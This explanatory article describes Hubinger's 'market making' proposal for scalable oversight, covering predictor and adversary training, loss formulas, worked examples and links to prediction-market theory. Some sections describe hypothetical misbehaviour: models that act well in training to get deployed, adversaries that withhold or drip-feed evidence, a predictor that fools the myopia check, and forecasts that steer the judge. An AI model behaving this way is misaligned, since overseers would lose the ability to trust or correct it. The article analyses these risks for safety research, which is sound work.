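# AI Safety via Market Making: Training a Model to Predict What a Judge Will Believe After Every Argument

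## What problem does market making address, and what does it build on?

*AI safety via market making* (2020), a post by Evan Hubinger on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a method for training an AI system to answer questions whose answers people cannot easily check. The method uses two models, a predictor and an adversary. The predictor forecasts what a human judge will believe about a question after hearing the arguments, and the adversary is rewarded for producing arguments that change the forecast. Training continues until further arguments no longer change the forecast, and the developers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary. The name comes from finance, where a market maker quotes a price at which others may buy or sell. Here the predictor is the market maker, its forecast is the price, and the adversary is the trader.

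### Supervising answers that nobody can check

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. This works only as well as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. They can do that well for a short summary of a news article, but may be almost unable to for a proof that few mathematicians could follow or a plan whose effects will take ten years to appear.

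In Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares the developer to an employer whose staff are much smarter than the employer is. If the job is to lay out the components on a computer chip, the employer can collect proposals, test them and pay for the best. This doesn't work if the job is to design an AI that will act on its own in the world. However many environments the employer tests it in, an AI built to serve the staff's interests would behave well in all of them so that the staff get paid. The employer could instead reward only proposals that they can understand and that look clearly good. But the staff would then have every reason to focus on making their proposals convincing, and as the proposals get more complicated, the gap between a convincing idea and a good one may widen.

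Refusing all AI advice that people cannot understand is safe in a sense, but it means permanently giving up a large range of things AI could do for them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Christiano gave the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument no human can understand. The people in charge can either approve the design and see what happens, or reject it.

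Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, or how to keep human supervision meaningful as models come to exceed their supervisors. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hopes that whenever people rely on a system's answer, it will trace back to a setting in which a human fully understood why it was correct. The human would then use the model as a tool for understanding and have little need to defer to it. Two earlier methods pursue roughly this goal, and Hubinger compares market making with both.

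### Debate

The better known of the two is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and the models learn by playing against copies of themselves.

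Suppose two models argue about whether a 400-page contract allows a tenant to sublet. One quotes a clause on page 12 that permits it, and the other points to a clause on page 310 that withdraws the permission. The judge can settle the question by reading only those two clauses.

The judge in this example could not have found either clause in the time available, but can compare them once the models present them. Because the models' rewards are opposed, each has a reason to bring up whatever the other has left out. The hope is that a misleading case is harder than an honest one to defend against a capable opponent. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the judge.

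Christiano's essay on Arbital describes a similar setup with people in place of models. One team proposes a plan, and a second team is paid for convincing the employer that the plan is bad. Ideally, the critics are smarter and better informed than the proposers and can observe as much of their thinking as possible. Christiano suggests that if the teams were machines, they might literally share one mental state. He also expects the critics to misbehave. They may claim that a flaw is serious but too subtle to explain, or use emotional appeals and threats, so he suggests allowing rebuttals and calling some outcomes a tie. The same worries apply to market making, where the adversary is also rewarded for changing someone's mind.

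### Amplification and HCH

In amplification, a human answers a hard question with a model's help. The human breaks the question into easier sub-questions, asks the model these, and combines the replies into an answer. Developers then train the model on the human's answers so that it learns to produce such answers on its own. The cycle repeats with the improved model as the assistant. The full name is iterated distillation and amplification, and "distillation" is the training step.

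A human deciding whether a town should build a bridge might ask the model what the bridge would cost and how much traffic it would carry, then weigh the replies. After training on many answers produced this way, the model can answer the bridge question passably on its own, and the human can use it to help with a harder question, such as the town's whole transport plan.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of this process. The definition is deliberately recursive, because the human can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. For example, someone who must count the letters in an archive that mention Lisbon gives half of the archive to one copy and half to another, and each copy divides its share in the same way. At the lowest level, a copy reads a single letter and reports one if it mentions Lisbon and zero if it doesn't.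 The copies above add up these counts and pass the totals back to the person who asked.

Nobody can build HCH, but it gives researchers something definite to argue about. If HCH would give good answers, and if training really does approach HCH, then amplification has the same strengths. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that debate and amplification are closely related. The Lisbon archive, for example, would also suit a debate. Two models that disagree about the total must disagree about at least one of the halves, then about a half of that half, and so on, until the judge has to read only the one letter in dispute.

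### Prices as probabilities

The other main idea behind market making comes from prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. In the simplest kind, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a "no" share pays the reverse.

Suppose "yes" trades at 60 cents and "no" at 40 cents. A trader who puts the chance of the event at 70% expects a "yes" share to return 70 cents on average, so they have a reason to buy, which pushes the "yes" price up. A trader who puts the chance at 50% expects 50 cents from a 40-cent "no" share, and buying it pushes the "yes" price down. The price settles where nobody with money to spend expects a profit from buying either share. If it settles at 60 cents, an observer can treat that as the market's estimate of a 60% chance. The estimate is approximate, because fees, risk aversion and a shortage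 of traders can all keep the price from matching what people believe.

Traders in a prediction market could bet on what a particular person will conclude about a question, just as they bet on elections or football matches, provided that the person eventually announces a conclusion. The price would then be a forecast of that person's opinion, and it would be accurate if it matched the opinion, even if the opinion was wrong.

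### Paying an informant for each change of mind

Before Hubinger's post, the researcher Katja Grace described a closely similar way of paying for information in *How to buy a truth from a liar*. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow some plan, and an informant has a lot of evidence, but the buyer does not trust the informant. The buyer can verify that each piece of evidence is genuine, but the informant chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer. The buyer cannot pay extra for the truth, because knowing when to pay would require already knowing the answer.

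Grace's solution is to pay the informant a fee, say $100, every time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. Consider a buyer who starts out believing "no" but would believe "yes" after seeing all the evidence. The informant may earn several fees by alternating between documents that favour "yes" and documents that favour "no". But an informant who stops while the buyer believes "no" misses a fee, because showing all the remaining evidence would change the buyer's mind once more. An informant who wants to earn as much as possible therefore leaves the buyer believing "yes", perhaps without having shown all the evidence.

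The buyer might cheat by privately accepting the evidence while never admitting to a change of mind. Grace's remedy is to attach consequences to the stated belief. If the question bears on a decision, the buyer commits in advance to act on whatever belief they have declared when the period ends. Otherwise, they can commit to a bet. She adds that the buyer need not be a perfect reasoner, since the scheme only requires some probability that the full evidence would change their mind. It also seems to her to work for questions about what one ought to do, even when the informant neither shares nor understands the buyer's values. This makes it attractive for work on AI systems, whose values are in doubt.

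The "truth" the buyer reaches is the conclusion they would draw from all the informant's evidence, so it is only as good as that evidence and the buyer's reasoning. Grace also assumes that the informant can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A language model that writes arguments can forge evidence, so her reasoning does not apply to it without some other way to catch falsehoods.

Hubinger reports that Christiano considered Grace's proposal but eventually rejected it, reasoning that an informant who thought ahead would split the evidence into ever smaller pieces to collect more payments.

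### Hubinger's proposal

Hubinger's post dates from mid-2020. It refers to an overview of alignment proposals that he published on 29 May, and another post on the forum linked to it on 3 July. He thanks Abram Demski, Paul Christiano and Kate Woolverton for conversations about some of the ideas behind it. He describes the scheme as a version of debate and as "prosaic", the field's term for proposals that rely on current machine learning techniques rather than a future theoretical breakthrough. The market analogy originally led him to the scheme, and he noticed its resemblance to Grace's proposal only while working out the details.

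The analogy begins with a trader who has an unusual power. Ordinary traders forecast an event, but this one can also take actions that change how likely the event is. Let the price of a "yes" share be p, let the trader have a budget B too small to move the market, and let q be the probability of the event after the trader has acted. If q is higher than p the trader should spend the budget on "yes" shares, and if it is lower, on "no" shares. The expected profit is the larger of two quantities:

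B × (q − p) / p  for "yes" shares, and  B × (p − q) / (1 − p)  for "no" shares.

For example, if the price is 60 cents and the trader has $60, it can buy 100 "yes" shares or 150 "no" shares. If its action raises the probability to 90%, the "yes" shares earn an average profit of $30. If its action lowers the probability to 30%, the "no" shares earn an average profit of $45. The trader earns $1 per percentage point on "yes" shares and $1.50 on "no" shares, but in either direction it earns more the further its action moves the probability from the price.

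When the price in such a market stops moving, Hubinger interprets it as approximating the probability that the event would have after every possible manipulation, even if nobody has carried the manipulations out. If some available action could still shift the probability a long way, a trader could profit from it, and a price that accounted for the action would be better. This assumes that whoever sets the price can foresee what the manipulators might do.

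Hubinger makes use of this kind of manipulation, which is a nuisance or a crime in most markets, by having the market predict what a human judge will think about a question. The actions that change the judge's opinion are then arguments, and a stable price is an estimate of what the judge would think after hearing every argument for and against. This is close to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the view a person would hold after considering all the relevant arguments.

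In market making, the reward depends on how far a forecast moves, whereas in Grace's arrangement it depended on whether someone changed their mind. The larger difference is that Grace's buyer has to go through the evidence for each new question, while a predictor that has learned from many judged questions should be able to forecast what someone would believe after reading the evidence, without anyone having to read it.

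Hubinger assesses the scheme on four criteria from his earlier overview. Outer alignment is whether a model that perfectly achieved the training objective would give us what we want. In market making, the objective is to predict the judge's final belief accurately, so if false arguments sway the judge more than true ones, a perfect predictor will report a false belief. Inner alignment is whether the trained model pursues that objective and not some other goal. A model could forecast well throughout training because doing so gets it deployed, then behave differently afterwards. Market making has two models, and this might happen in either.

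The remaining criteria concern whether people would use the method. Training competitiveness is whether developers could build such a system without falling far behind those who use less careful methods. Hubinger thought they probably could, by fine-tuning existing language models (training them further on the new task), but he was unsure how well this would work and called for experiments. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do enough of what people want from advanced AI. Market making produces a system that answers questions, which Hubinger considered sufficient if the main uses are language and decision-making tasks, such as helping chief executives or AI researchers. It would be less useful for work that requires fine motor control.

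In market making, a predictor forecasts what a judge will finally believe about a question, and an adversary earns reward for each argument according to how far it moves that forecast. The judge reads the question and all of the adversary's arguments and gives an answer, which determines the predictor's score. Once no further argument would change the forecast, the developers discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions.

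## How does the training procedure work?

*AI safety via market making* first sets out the procedure for yes-or-no questions, where each forecast is a single number: the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes". A training run takes one question and goes through these steps:

1. The predictor reads the transcript, which at the start contains only the question, and forecasts the probability that the judge will state at the end of the run. Call this forecast p₁.
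2. The adversary reads the same transcript and writes an argument intended to change the forecast.
3. The developers add the argument to the transcript, and the predictor reads the longer version and makes a new forecast, p₂.
4. The adversary writes another argument, the predictor makes another forecast, and so on, until the run reaches a set number of rounds or the forecasts stop changing.
5. The judge reads the whole transcript and states a final probability, p*.

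Every forecast in the run, even p₁, is a forecast of p*, the judge's belief at the end. So if a strong objection is likely to come up later, the predictor should lower p₁ before anyone has made it.

The judge reads the transcript once, after the last argument, and the judge's resulting belief is the target for every forecast in the run. Until then, the predictor stands in for the judge, and the adversary tries to change the predictor's forecast. In the first version of the post, the adversary saw only the current forecast. Hubinger later let it ask the predictor any question, so that an argument can cite the predictor's answers to other questions. This access should also let the adversary test how a draft argument would change the forecast.

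### The two losses

A loss is a number that training adjusts a model to reduce. The predictor's loss for a forecast pₜ is its cross-entropy against the judge's final answer:

predictor's loss = −p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln (1 − pₜ)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the loss is measured in nats. Cross-entropy assigns a high loss to confident mistakes. If the judge ends up certain of "yes" (p* = 1), a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats and a forecast of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats.

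The loss is lowest when the forecast equals p*. Differentiating the formula with respect to the forecast gives its slope:

slope = (pₜ − p*) / (pₜ (1 − pₜ))

The denominator is positive for any forecast between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when the forecast is below p* and positive when it is above p*. The loss therefore falls until the forecast reaches p*, then rises.

In practice the predictor cannot know p* exactly, so the best it can do is forecast the average of the judge's possible final answers. If the judge ends at 0.9 half the time and at 0.1 the other half on a certain kind of question, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.5. That is also the right forecast for a judge who will certainly end up undecided, so someone who sees only the number cannot tell the two situations apart.

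The adversary's loss for an argument is minus the distance that the forecast moves afterwards:

adversary's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

Because of the minus sign, a larger movement in the forecast means a lower loss. It is easier to think of the distance moved as a reward. An argument that raises the forecast by 0.2 gets the same reward as one that lowers it by 0.2.

This formula uses the next forecast, but there isn't one after the last argument. Hubinger offers two solutions. The developers can use the judge's answer, which makes the last reward |p* − pₜ|, or they can run the predictor once more on the complete transcript and use that forecast.

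Only some methods of training the adversary need the extra forecast. Reinforcement learning uses only the size of the reward, so a number from a human judge is enough. Other methods calculate how a small change in the adversary's output would change the reward, working backward through every step in between. This is possible when the steps are computations in a neural network, but not when one of them is a human's judgment, so these methods need the extra forecast.

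### A worked run

Suppose the question is whether a long contract allows a tenant to sublet. The predictor's first forecast is 0.6. The adversary quotes a clause on page 310 that withdraws an earlier permission, and the forecast falls to 0.3. The adversary then quotes a later amendment that restores the permission for tenants who give a month's notice, and the forecast rises to 0.7. The third argument only restates the amendment. The judge reads all three arguments and answers 0.7. The developers use this answer to calculate the last reward.

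| Round | Forecast | Predictor's loss (nats) | Value that follows | Adversary's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.950 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.7 (judge's answer) | 0 |

The third forecast exactly matches the judge's answer of 0.7 but still has a loss of 0.611 nats. This is the lowest possible loss for that answer, because the judge is uncertain. The avoidable loss is the excess over this minimum, which is 0.022 nats for the first forecast and 0.339 for the second.

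A predictor that ignored the arguments and forecast 0.6 all three times would have had a lower total loss, 1.90 nats instead of 2.19. The second forecast mistakenly gave the clause on page 310 too much weight when a good reply to it existed. Training on this run pushes both the first and second forecasts up towards 0.7. After many such runs, the predictor should learn which objections usually have an answer, and should be able to allow for both the objection and the answer before seeing either.

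The adversary received a total reward of 0.7, although the last forecast was only 0.1 away from the first. It received 0.3 of that total for an argument that moved the forecast away from the judge's eventual answer. An adversary that planned several arguments ahead could try to exploit such rewards, so Hubinger requires one that optimizes only the reward for its current argument. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) proposes a different reward, which scores each message at the end in light of everything the judge has read.

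### Why the developers keep only the predictor

After training, the developers discard the adversary, give the predictor a new question without any arguments, and use its first forecast as the answer. Hubinger's reason for discarding the adversary is that its objective is highly unstable, because the predictor keeps learning to include the adversary's information in its own estimates.

In the contract example, the adversary earns a reward for quoting the amendment only while the predictor fails to allow for it. Once the predictor has learned that contracts like this one often have such amendments, its first forecast will reflect them, and quoting one will earn little. The adversary then has to find another argument that the predictor has missed. If training succeeded completely, no argument would move the forecast, so every argument would earn zero reward and the adversary would have no reason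 to prefer an informative one to nonsense.

The adversary's output would therefore be a poor guide for users, even though its arguments were useful in training. But without it, a user surprised by the answer 0.7 has no clause or amendment to look up. Hubinger accepts that a system that answers only yes-or-no questions may not be very useful without explanations, especially as some of its answers will certainly be wrong.

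### What a trader would earn

The idea of rewarding changes in the prediction comes from the market analogy, but a trader's earnings follow a slightly different formula from the adversary's reward. Suppose, as before, that a trader with a budget B can change the probability of an event from the price p to q.

The trader buys whichever kind of share pays more. Counting the original budget as well as the profit, that purchase returns:

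expected return = B × max( q/p , (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

The first fraction applies to "yes" shares and the second to "no" shares. If the action changes nothing, both equal 1 and the trader gets the budget back.

Hubinger notes that the trader's profit looks a lot like the distance the price moves, but with different slopes for increases and decreases. The profit per unit of probability is B/p for an increase and B/(1 − p) for a decrease. When the price is 0.5, both slopes equal 2B, and the profit is exactly proportional to the distance moved. When the price is close to 0 or 1, the slopes are very different.

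If the price is 0.1, an action that raises the probability to 0.2 returns 2B, a profit of B. An action that lowers it to 0 returns only about 1.11B, a profit of 0.11B. The adversary would earn the same from either action because both move the probability by 0.1, but the trader profits nine times as much from the first. The trader would even prefer weak evidence that raised the probability to 0.12, for a profit of 0.2B, to a complete disproof, although the adversary would earn five times as much from the disproof as from the weak evidence.

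The analogy therefore supports rewarding movement in general, but it does not lead to Hubinger's particular formula. Both formulas reward any movement and give no reward when nothing moves, so the same forecasts are stable under both. They differ in which argument the adversary should make first. This can affect the outcome when rounds are limited, because the judge reads only the arguments the adversary had time to make.

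The adversary also differs from the trader in that the trader profits from a change in the true probability of the event, while the adversary (except perhaps on the last step) is rewarded for changing the predictor's forecast, which may be wrong about the judge. For example, if the predictor overestimates how much statistics impress the judge, the adversary can earn reward by citing statistics that wouldn't persuade the judge. This should stop once the judge's answers have corrected the predictor, but until then the adversary is learning to persuade the predictor and may be learning little about the judge.

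### Questions with open answers

Hubinger extends the procedure to any question that the judge can answer in writing. The steps stay the same, but each forecast is a probability distribution over all the answers that the judge might write. A language model can represent this distribution because it gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

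At the end of the run, the judge writes an answer, a*. The predictor's loss for a forecast Pₜ is −ln Pₜ(a*), where Pₜ(a*) is the probability the forecast gave that answer. This is the same loss as in the yes-or-no version when the judge ends up certain. The judge's answer can also include reasons, so the predictor can learn to forecast those too, which partly replaces the missing explanations.

Distance between two numbers no longer works as a payment, because the forecasts are whole distributions. The adversary's payment is instead the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution serves as a forecast of another. With the new forecast as the one to be predicted and the old forecast as the prediction, the formula is:

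KL(Pₜ₊₁ ‖ Pₜ) = sum over all answers a of Pₜ₊₁(a) × ln( Pₜ₊₁(a) / Pₜ(a) )

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It equals the average extra loss from relying on the old forecast if the judge's answers followed the new one. The avoidable losses in the contract example, 0.022 and 0.339 nats, are also KL divergences, with the judge's final answer in place of the new forecast. Unlike a distance, the KL divergence usually changes if the two distributions swap places.

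Suppose the question is now when the tenant may sublet, with three possible answers. The predictor gives 0.5 to "never", 0.4 to "with the landlord's consent" and 0.1 to "at any time". If an argument moves 0.4 of the probability from "never" to "with the landlord's consent", the adversary earns 0.39 nats. Moving the same amount from "never" to "at any time" would earn it 0.64 nats, because that answer started with a lower probability.

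The KL payment also applies to yes-or-no questions, where it ranks arguments differently from both earlier formulas. The table compares the three for a forecast that starts at 0.1.

| Change in forecast | Absolute distance | Trader's profit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | B | 0.044 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 0.1 | 0.11B | 0.105 |

The trader's reward favors making an unlikely claim look more likely, while the KL reward favors ruling it out. A reward based on absolute distance favors neither. Switching from the yes-or-no version to the open one would therefore also change the kind of argument the adversary looks for.

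Another complication is that a distribution over pieces of text depends on wording as well as meaning. "Only if the landlord agrees" and "with the landlord's consent" are different strings that express the same belief. If an argument led the judge to switch from one phrase to the other, the forecast would change and the adversary would be rewarded, even though the judge still believed the same thing. Developers could limit this by having the judge choose from a fixed list of answers, but that would remove some of the freedom that the open version was meant to provide.

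### When to stop

Hubinger lets developers end a run after a fixed number of rounds, when the forecasts converge, or based on some combination of the two.

A fixed number of rounds is simpler and lets the developers know in advance how much the judge will have to read. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the procedure in this form. But the predictor then learns what the judge will believe after that many arguments, which may differ from what the judge would believe after all of them. If the contract run had ended after one argument, the judge would have read about page 310 and nothing about the amendment, and might well have answered 0.3. The right number of rounds also depends on the question, since three may be enough for a lease but far too few for a question about monetary policy.

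Stopping at convergence fits the market analogy better. Hubinger acknowledges that a run has a limited number of steps, whereas a stable market price is supposed to reflect every possible manipulation. He answers that once the forecast has converged, no single further argument should change it much, because the adversary would already have used any argument that could. This assumes a capable adversary, since a weak one may have failed to find such an argument. It also covers only one further argument at a time. Two documents might each leave the judge's belief unchanged but together prove that a signature was forged.

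Developers also need a definite test for convergence. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tried a version of market making with language models. It ended a run when the highest and lowest of the last three forecasts were no more than 0.2 apart, or after ten forecasts if this never happened. The contract run would not pass the test after its third forecast, because 0.3 and 0.7 are 0.4 apart. If the forecast then stayed at 0.7, the run would end at the fifth.

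A threshold of 0.2 is fairly loose. Forecasts of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58 would pass, even though each argument still raises the forecast by 0.08 and the predicted answer changes from a probable "no" to a probable "yes". A stricter threshold would reject this sequence, but runs would last longer and the judge would have more to read.

A good predictor may also pass such a test too early. Its first forecast already allows for arguments that usually come later, so its forecasts may barely move in the first few rounds, and the run may end before the adversary has made those arguments. The judge would then answer based on the few arguments in the transcript, and training would use that answer as the target for every forecast. A minimum number of rounds would help, but the developers would again have to decide how many arguments are enough.

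## Does training settle on a stable answer?

Users can rely on the predictor's first forecast only if training brings the two models to a state where that forecast is accurate and no further argument moves it. Whether training reaches that state depends largely on how the adversary tries to earn its reward.

### Feeding out evidence in small pieces

Christiano's objection to *How to buy a truth from a liar* applies here too. As Hubinger acknowledges in *AI safety via market making*, an adversary that optimizes its total reward over a run could get more reward by splitting up its evidence. How much more depends on the reward formula.

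In the yes-or-no version, the adversary earns the distance that the forecast moves, so it can earn more by splitting evidence that points both ways across several arguments. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and each document is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.1, until it reaches 0 or 1. This takes 25 documents on average, so an adversary that shows them one at a time earns about 2.5. If it put them all into one argument, the forecast would go straight to 0 or 1 and the adversary would earn only 0.5. If each document moved the forecast by 0.05 instead, the adversary would need 100 on average and would earn about 5. Splitting gains nothing when all the evidence points the same way, because a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4 whether it takes one argument or ten.

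A well-trained predictor limits this gain. If the transcript gave reason to expect a higher forecast later, the predictor should already have raised its forecast, so an accurate forecast never drifts in a predictable direction. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. According to *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (2012), the expected total movement of such a sequence over k steps is at most a constant times the square root of k. For a yes-or-no question, the constant is at most one half, so the average gain is at most 5 over 100 arguments and 10 over 400. The limit does not apply early in training, when the predictor has not yet learned the adversary's habits and its forecasts still drift predictably.

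The KL reward, which Hubinger uses for open questions, removes the gain from dividing the evidence if the predictor is accurate. The adversary's expected total reward is the same however it divides the evidence, because the total depends only on how much can be learned about the judge's final answer from all of it. In the example with 25 documents, the adversary would expect 0.69 nats whether it showed them singly or together. Christiano's objection therefore applies more strongly to the yes-or-no version than to the open one.

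Economists have studied this incentive in a model of entertainment. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) measure surprise by how far an audience's current belief is from its previous one, and they work out how to release information over time to maximize it. They apply the model to mystery novels, game shows and sports. A far-sighted adversary in the yes-or-no version has much the same objective as the novelist in their model, and the judge would have to read every argument the adversary uses to shift its belief back and forth.

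### Per-step and per-episode myopia

Hubinger's solution is per-step myopia, which means the adversary optimizes only the reward for its current output. Such an adversary should put everything that pushes the forecast in its chosen direction into a single argument, since holding some of it back would only reduce that reward.

Debate requires per-episode myopia, which means that a debater cares only about its reward in the current debate. It has to plan across its own turns, because a good opening statement prepares for later replies. But it should not lose one debate on purpose to do better in others, or behave well throughout training so that developers deploy it.

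Hubinger considers the need for myopia "more of a feature than a bug". Other training schemes need it too. In imitative amplification, where the model learns to copy the human's answers, a model that cared about later steps might answer in ways that made the human easier to predict. Ordinary reinforcement learning probably needs per-episode myopia, because an agent without it could deceive its developers in some episodes to get deployed and collect more reward in others.

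He also expects per-step myopia to be easier to verify, because an inspector only has to detect whether the model plans more than one step ahead. A debater may plan several moves ahead within the debate, so an inspector would have to work out whether that planning extends past the debate's end, which seems very difficult.

This advantage is clearer for a predictor that outputs a single number than for the adversary. A language model writes an argument one small piece of text at a time and earns its reward only when the argument is complete, so any competent adversary has to plan over hundreds of pieces. The inspector will find this multi-step planning and must then determine whether it stops at the end of the argument. Debate poses the same kind of problem, but here the planning should stop sooner and the inspector has less text to examine.

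### Traders who bluff or delay

Research on prediction markets describes more exactly what can go wrong without myopia. Much of it concerns the market scoring rule, designed by the economist Robin Hanson, in which each trader changes the market's current probability to a new one. When the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. The scoring rule is "proper", meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

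*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) analyses the version that uses logarithms. A trader who believes the new probability expects a profit proportional to the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities. Hubinger's KL payment is what a trader in this market would expect to earn if the new forecast were correct, so the open version of market making is closer to a real market than the yes-or-no version is.

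A trader who trades only once in such a market should report their belief. This guarantee covers only myopic traders, and *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) describes how long-term planning often leads traders to withhold information or deceive others. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) examines the smallest case, a three-round market in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice may gain by withholding information in the first round, or possibly by bluffing, which means betting against her own information to profit from Bob's mistake.

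Whether bluffing pays depends on how the traders' private information is related. Chen and colleagues give the example of a market on whether a factory used good materials, where each customer knows whether their own product broke within a month. If the chance of breaking is 1% with good materials and 10% with bad ones, each customer has separate evidence of the same hidden fact. Immediate honest betting is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no trader would gain by departing alone. In a market on an election, each voter privately knows their own vote, and the votes are independent and together determine the outcome. Immediate honest betting is not an equilibrium there, and if trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

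Chen and Waggoner's *Informational Substitutes* (2017) generalises this result. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who has the other, such as a barometer reading and the sight of a cloudy sky. They are complements if each is worth more to someone who has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close, and neither alone is much help in predicting it. Traders rush to reveal their information in every equilibrium if it consists of strong enough substitutes, but delay for as long as possible if it consists of strong enough complements.

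Arguments are often complements. A rebuttal is useless until someone has raised the objection, and a proof may need all its lemmas. Market making also has only one adversary, so it lacks the competition that makes traders rush. The nearest case in finance is an insider with a monopoly on some information. Chen and colleagues note that such an insider leaks it gradually to make a larger profit.

The proposed remedy is to shrink the payoffs from later trades. With this discounting, the price converges exponentially to the full-information price in every equilibrium. Developers could similarly reward the adversary less for later arguments, which would weaken its reason to delay without requiring a model that ignores the future completely. However, the theorem covers bets on an event that the traders cannot change, while an adversary's arguments change the judge's answer itself.

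Per-step myopia removes the adversary's reason to delay, but it creates another problem with complementary evidence. If one document changes nobody's mind until a second appears, an adversary that maximizes only its current reward gains nothing by showing the first. The judge will see both only if they fit into one argument, so developers who limit the length of arguments to save the judge's time also limit which complementary evidence the judge will see.

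### Checking that the models are myopic

The developers can reward each argument for its own effect alone, which Hubinger thinks is a good start. But he told Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who questioned the scheme in the comments on the post, that this only means the training doesn't push the adversary to plan ahead. The adversary might still learn to do so.

Hubinger therefore adds an oversight term to each model's loss. The judge, who has access to the model, estimates whether it is myopic, and the loss uses this estimate to discourage far-sighted models. People are poor at judging such things unaided, so the predictor helps by also forecasting the judge's belief about whether the model is myopic. The developers would need to train the predictor on many questions about oversight. The approach comes from Hubinger's earlier work on relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer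 inspects a model during training and steers it away from unacceptable behaviour.

The predictor is itself one of the models under inspection. If it had already learned to deceive people, it could report that the judge would find it myopic, and so pass the check. Hubinger hopes to start early enough to catch far-sighted planning as it first appears, while the predictor is still trustworthy. Each version of the predictor would then help certify the next. This works only if the ability to detect such planning stays ahead of the ability to conceal it at every stage, and a predictor early in training may be too weak to help much.

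Training is also circular in a second way, because the adversary writes the transcripts from which the predictor learns what the judge will believe about oversight. A far-sighted adversary would have a strong reason to argue that it was harmless. The penalty could also teach a model to plan in ways nobody recognises, since it discourages only the planning that the judge detects.

Hubinger wrote to Shah that whether such a check would work was "still pretty unknown". He told another commenter that reasoning about the simplest model that fits the training data generally suggests that setups like this one produce a deceptive model, or at least an unintended one. He offered market making as a good target to aim for, with properties that might make the remaining problem easier to solve.

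### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor whose only task is to be accurate can still affect what it forecasts. In market making, this can happen because the adversary may cite the predictor's forecasts, which the judge then reads before answering.

For example, suppose a judge would answer 0.6 on the arguments alone but gives the predictor's forecast 95% of the weight and their own reading 5%. If the forecast is 0.6, the judge answers 0.6, and the predictor's loss is 0.67 nats. If the forecast is 0.9, the judge answers 0.885, and the loss is only 0.36 nats. The second forecast is slightly inaccurate, but its loss is much lower because it makes the judge more certain. A predictor that accounted for its influence on the judge would choose 0.9 over 0.6. If the judge deferred completely, every forecast would be accurate.

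*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains that proper scoring rules give better expected scores when outcomes are more predictable, so a forecaster that can influence outcomes gains by making them more predictable. Hubinger answers that a myopic predictor can behave like a counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if the forecast had no influence. Ordinary training helps because it treats the judge's answer as a fixed target and does not reward the predictor for changing it.

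But Hudson lists four ways in which such influence-seeking could arise even without training that directly rewards it:

- The model may search for the forecast with the best expected score.
- Some other pressure, such as economic competition between models, may select those that score well.
- A model that learned from historical data, where it had no influence, may generalise badly to a setting where it has some.
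- Developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training.

Developers could also keep the forecasts out of the judge's sight, but this would rule out the arguments that cite them.

A related problem arises in markets whose traders help decide the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two people, Alice and Bob, who can each cast a vote and may also bet on the result. If Bob is unlikely to bet, Alice predicts his vote and the price reflects the expected outcome. If he is likely to bet, she sets a price that lets them split the profit, and an observer who reads that price as a forecast will be misled.

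A forecast can also make itself wrong by changing the outcome it predicts. Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of death without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% is wrong because the patient then gets the care, and a forecast of 20% is wrong because the patient then doesn't. Gradient training never converges in this case, and the forecast keeps moving back and forth across the 70% line. An adversary that reacts to the forecast can cause the same problem for the predictor.

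### Shah's objection

Shah doubted that the two models would settle. A fully trained predictor would leave the adversary with no reward, so whenever the predictor came close to the judge's final answer, the adversary would gain by varying its arguments unpredictably. The predictor could not then know which arguments the judge would read, and its forecast would move whenever one arrived. Training would either never settle or settle on a random mixture of arguments, with the predictor right only part of the time.

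Shah illustrated this with coins. Somebody flips N coins, and the question is how many came up heads. The predictor and the adversary can see all of them, but the judge can look at only one coin per argument. At the end, the judge's answer is the number of heads they have seen plus half the number of coins they haven't seen. The adversary's strategy is to reveal a random new coin each time.

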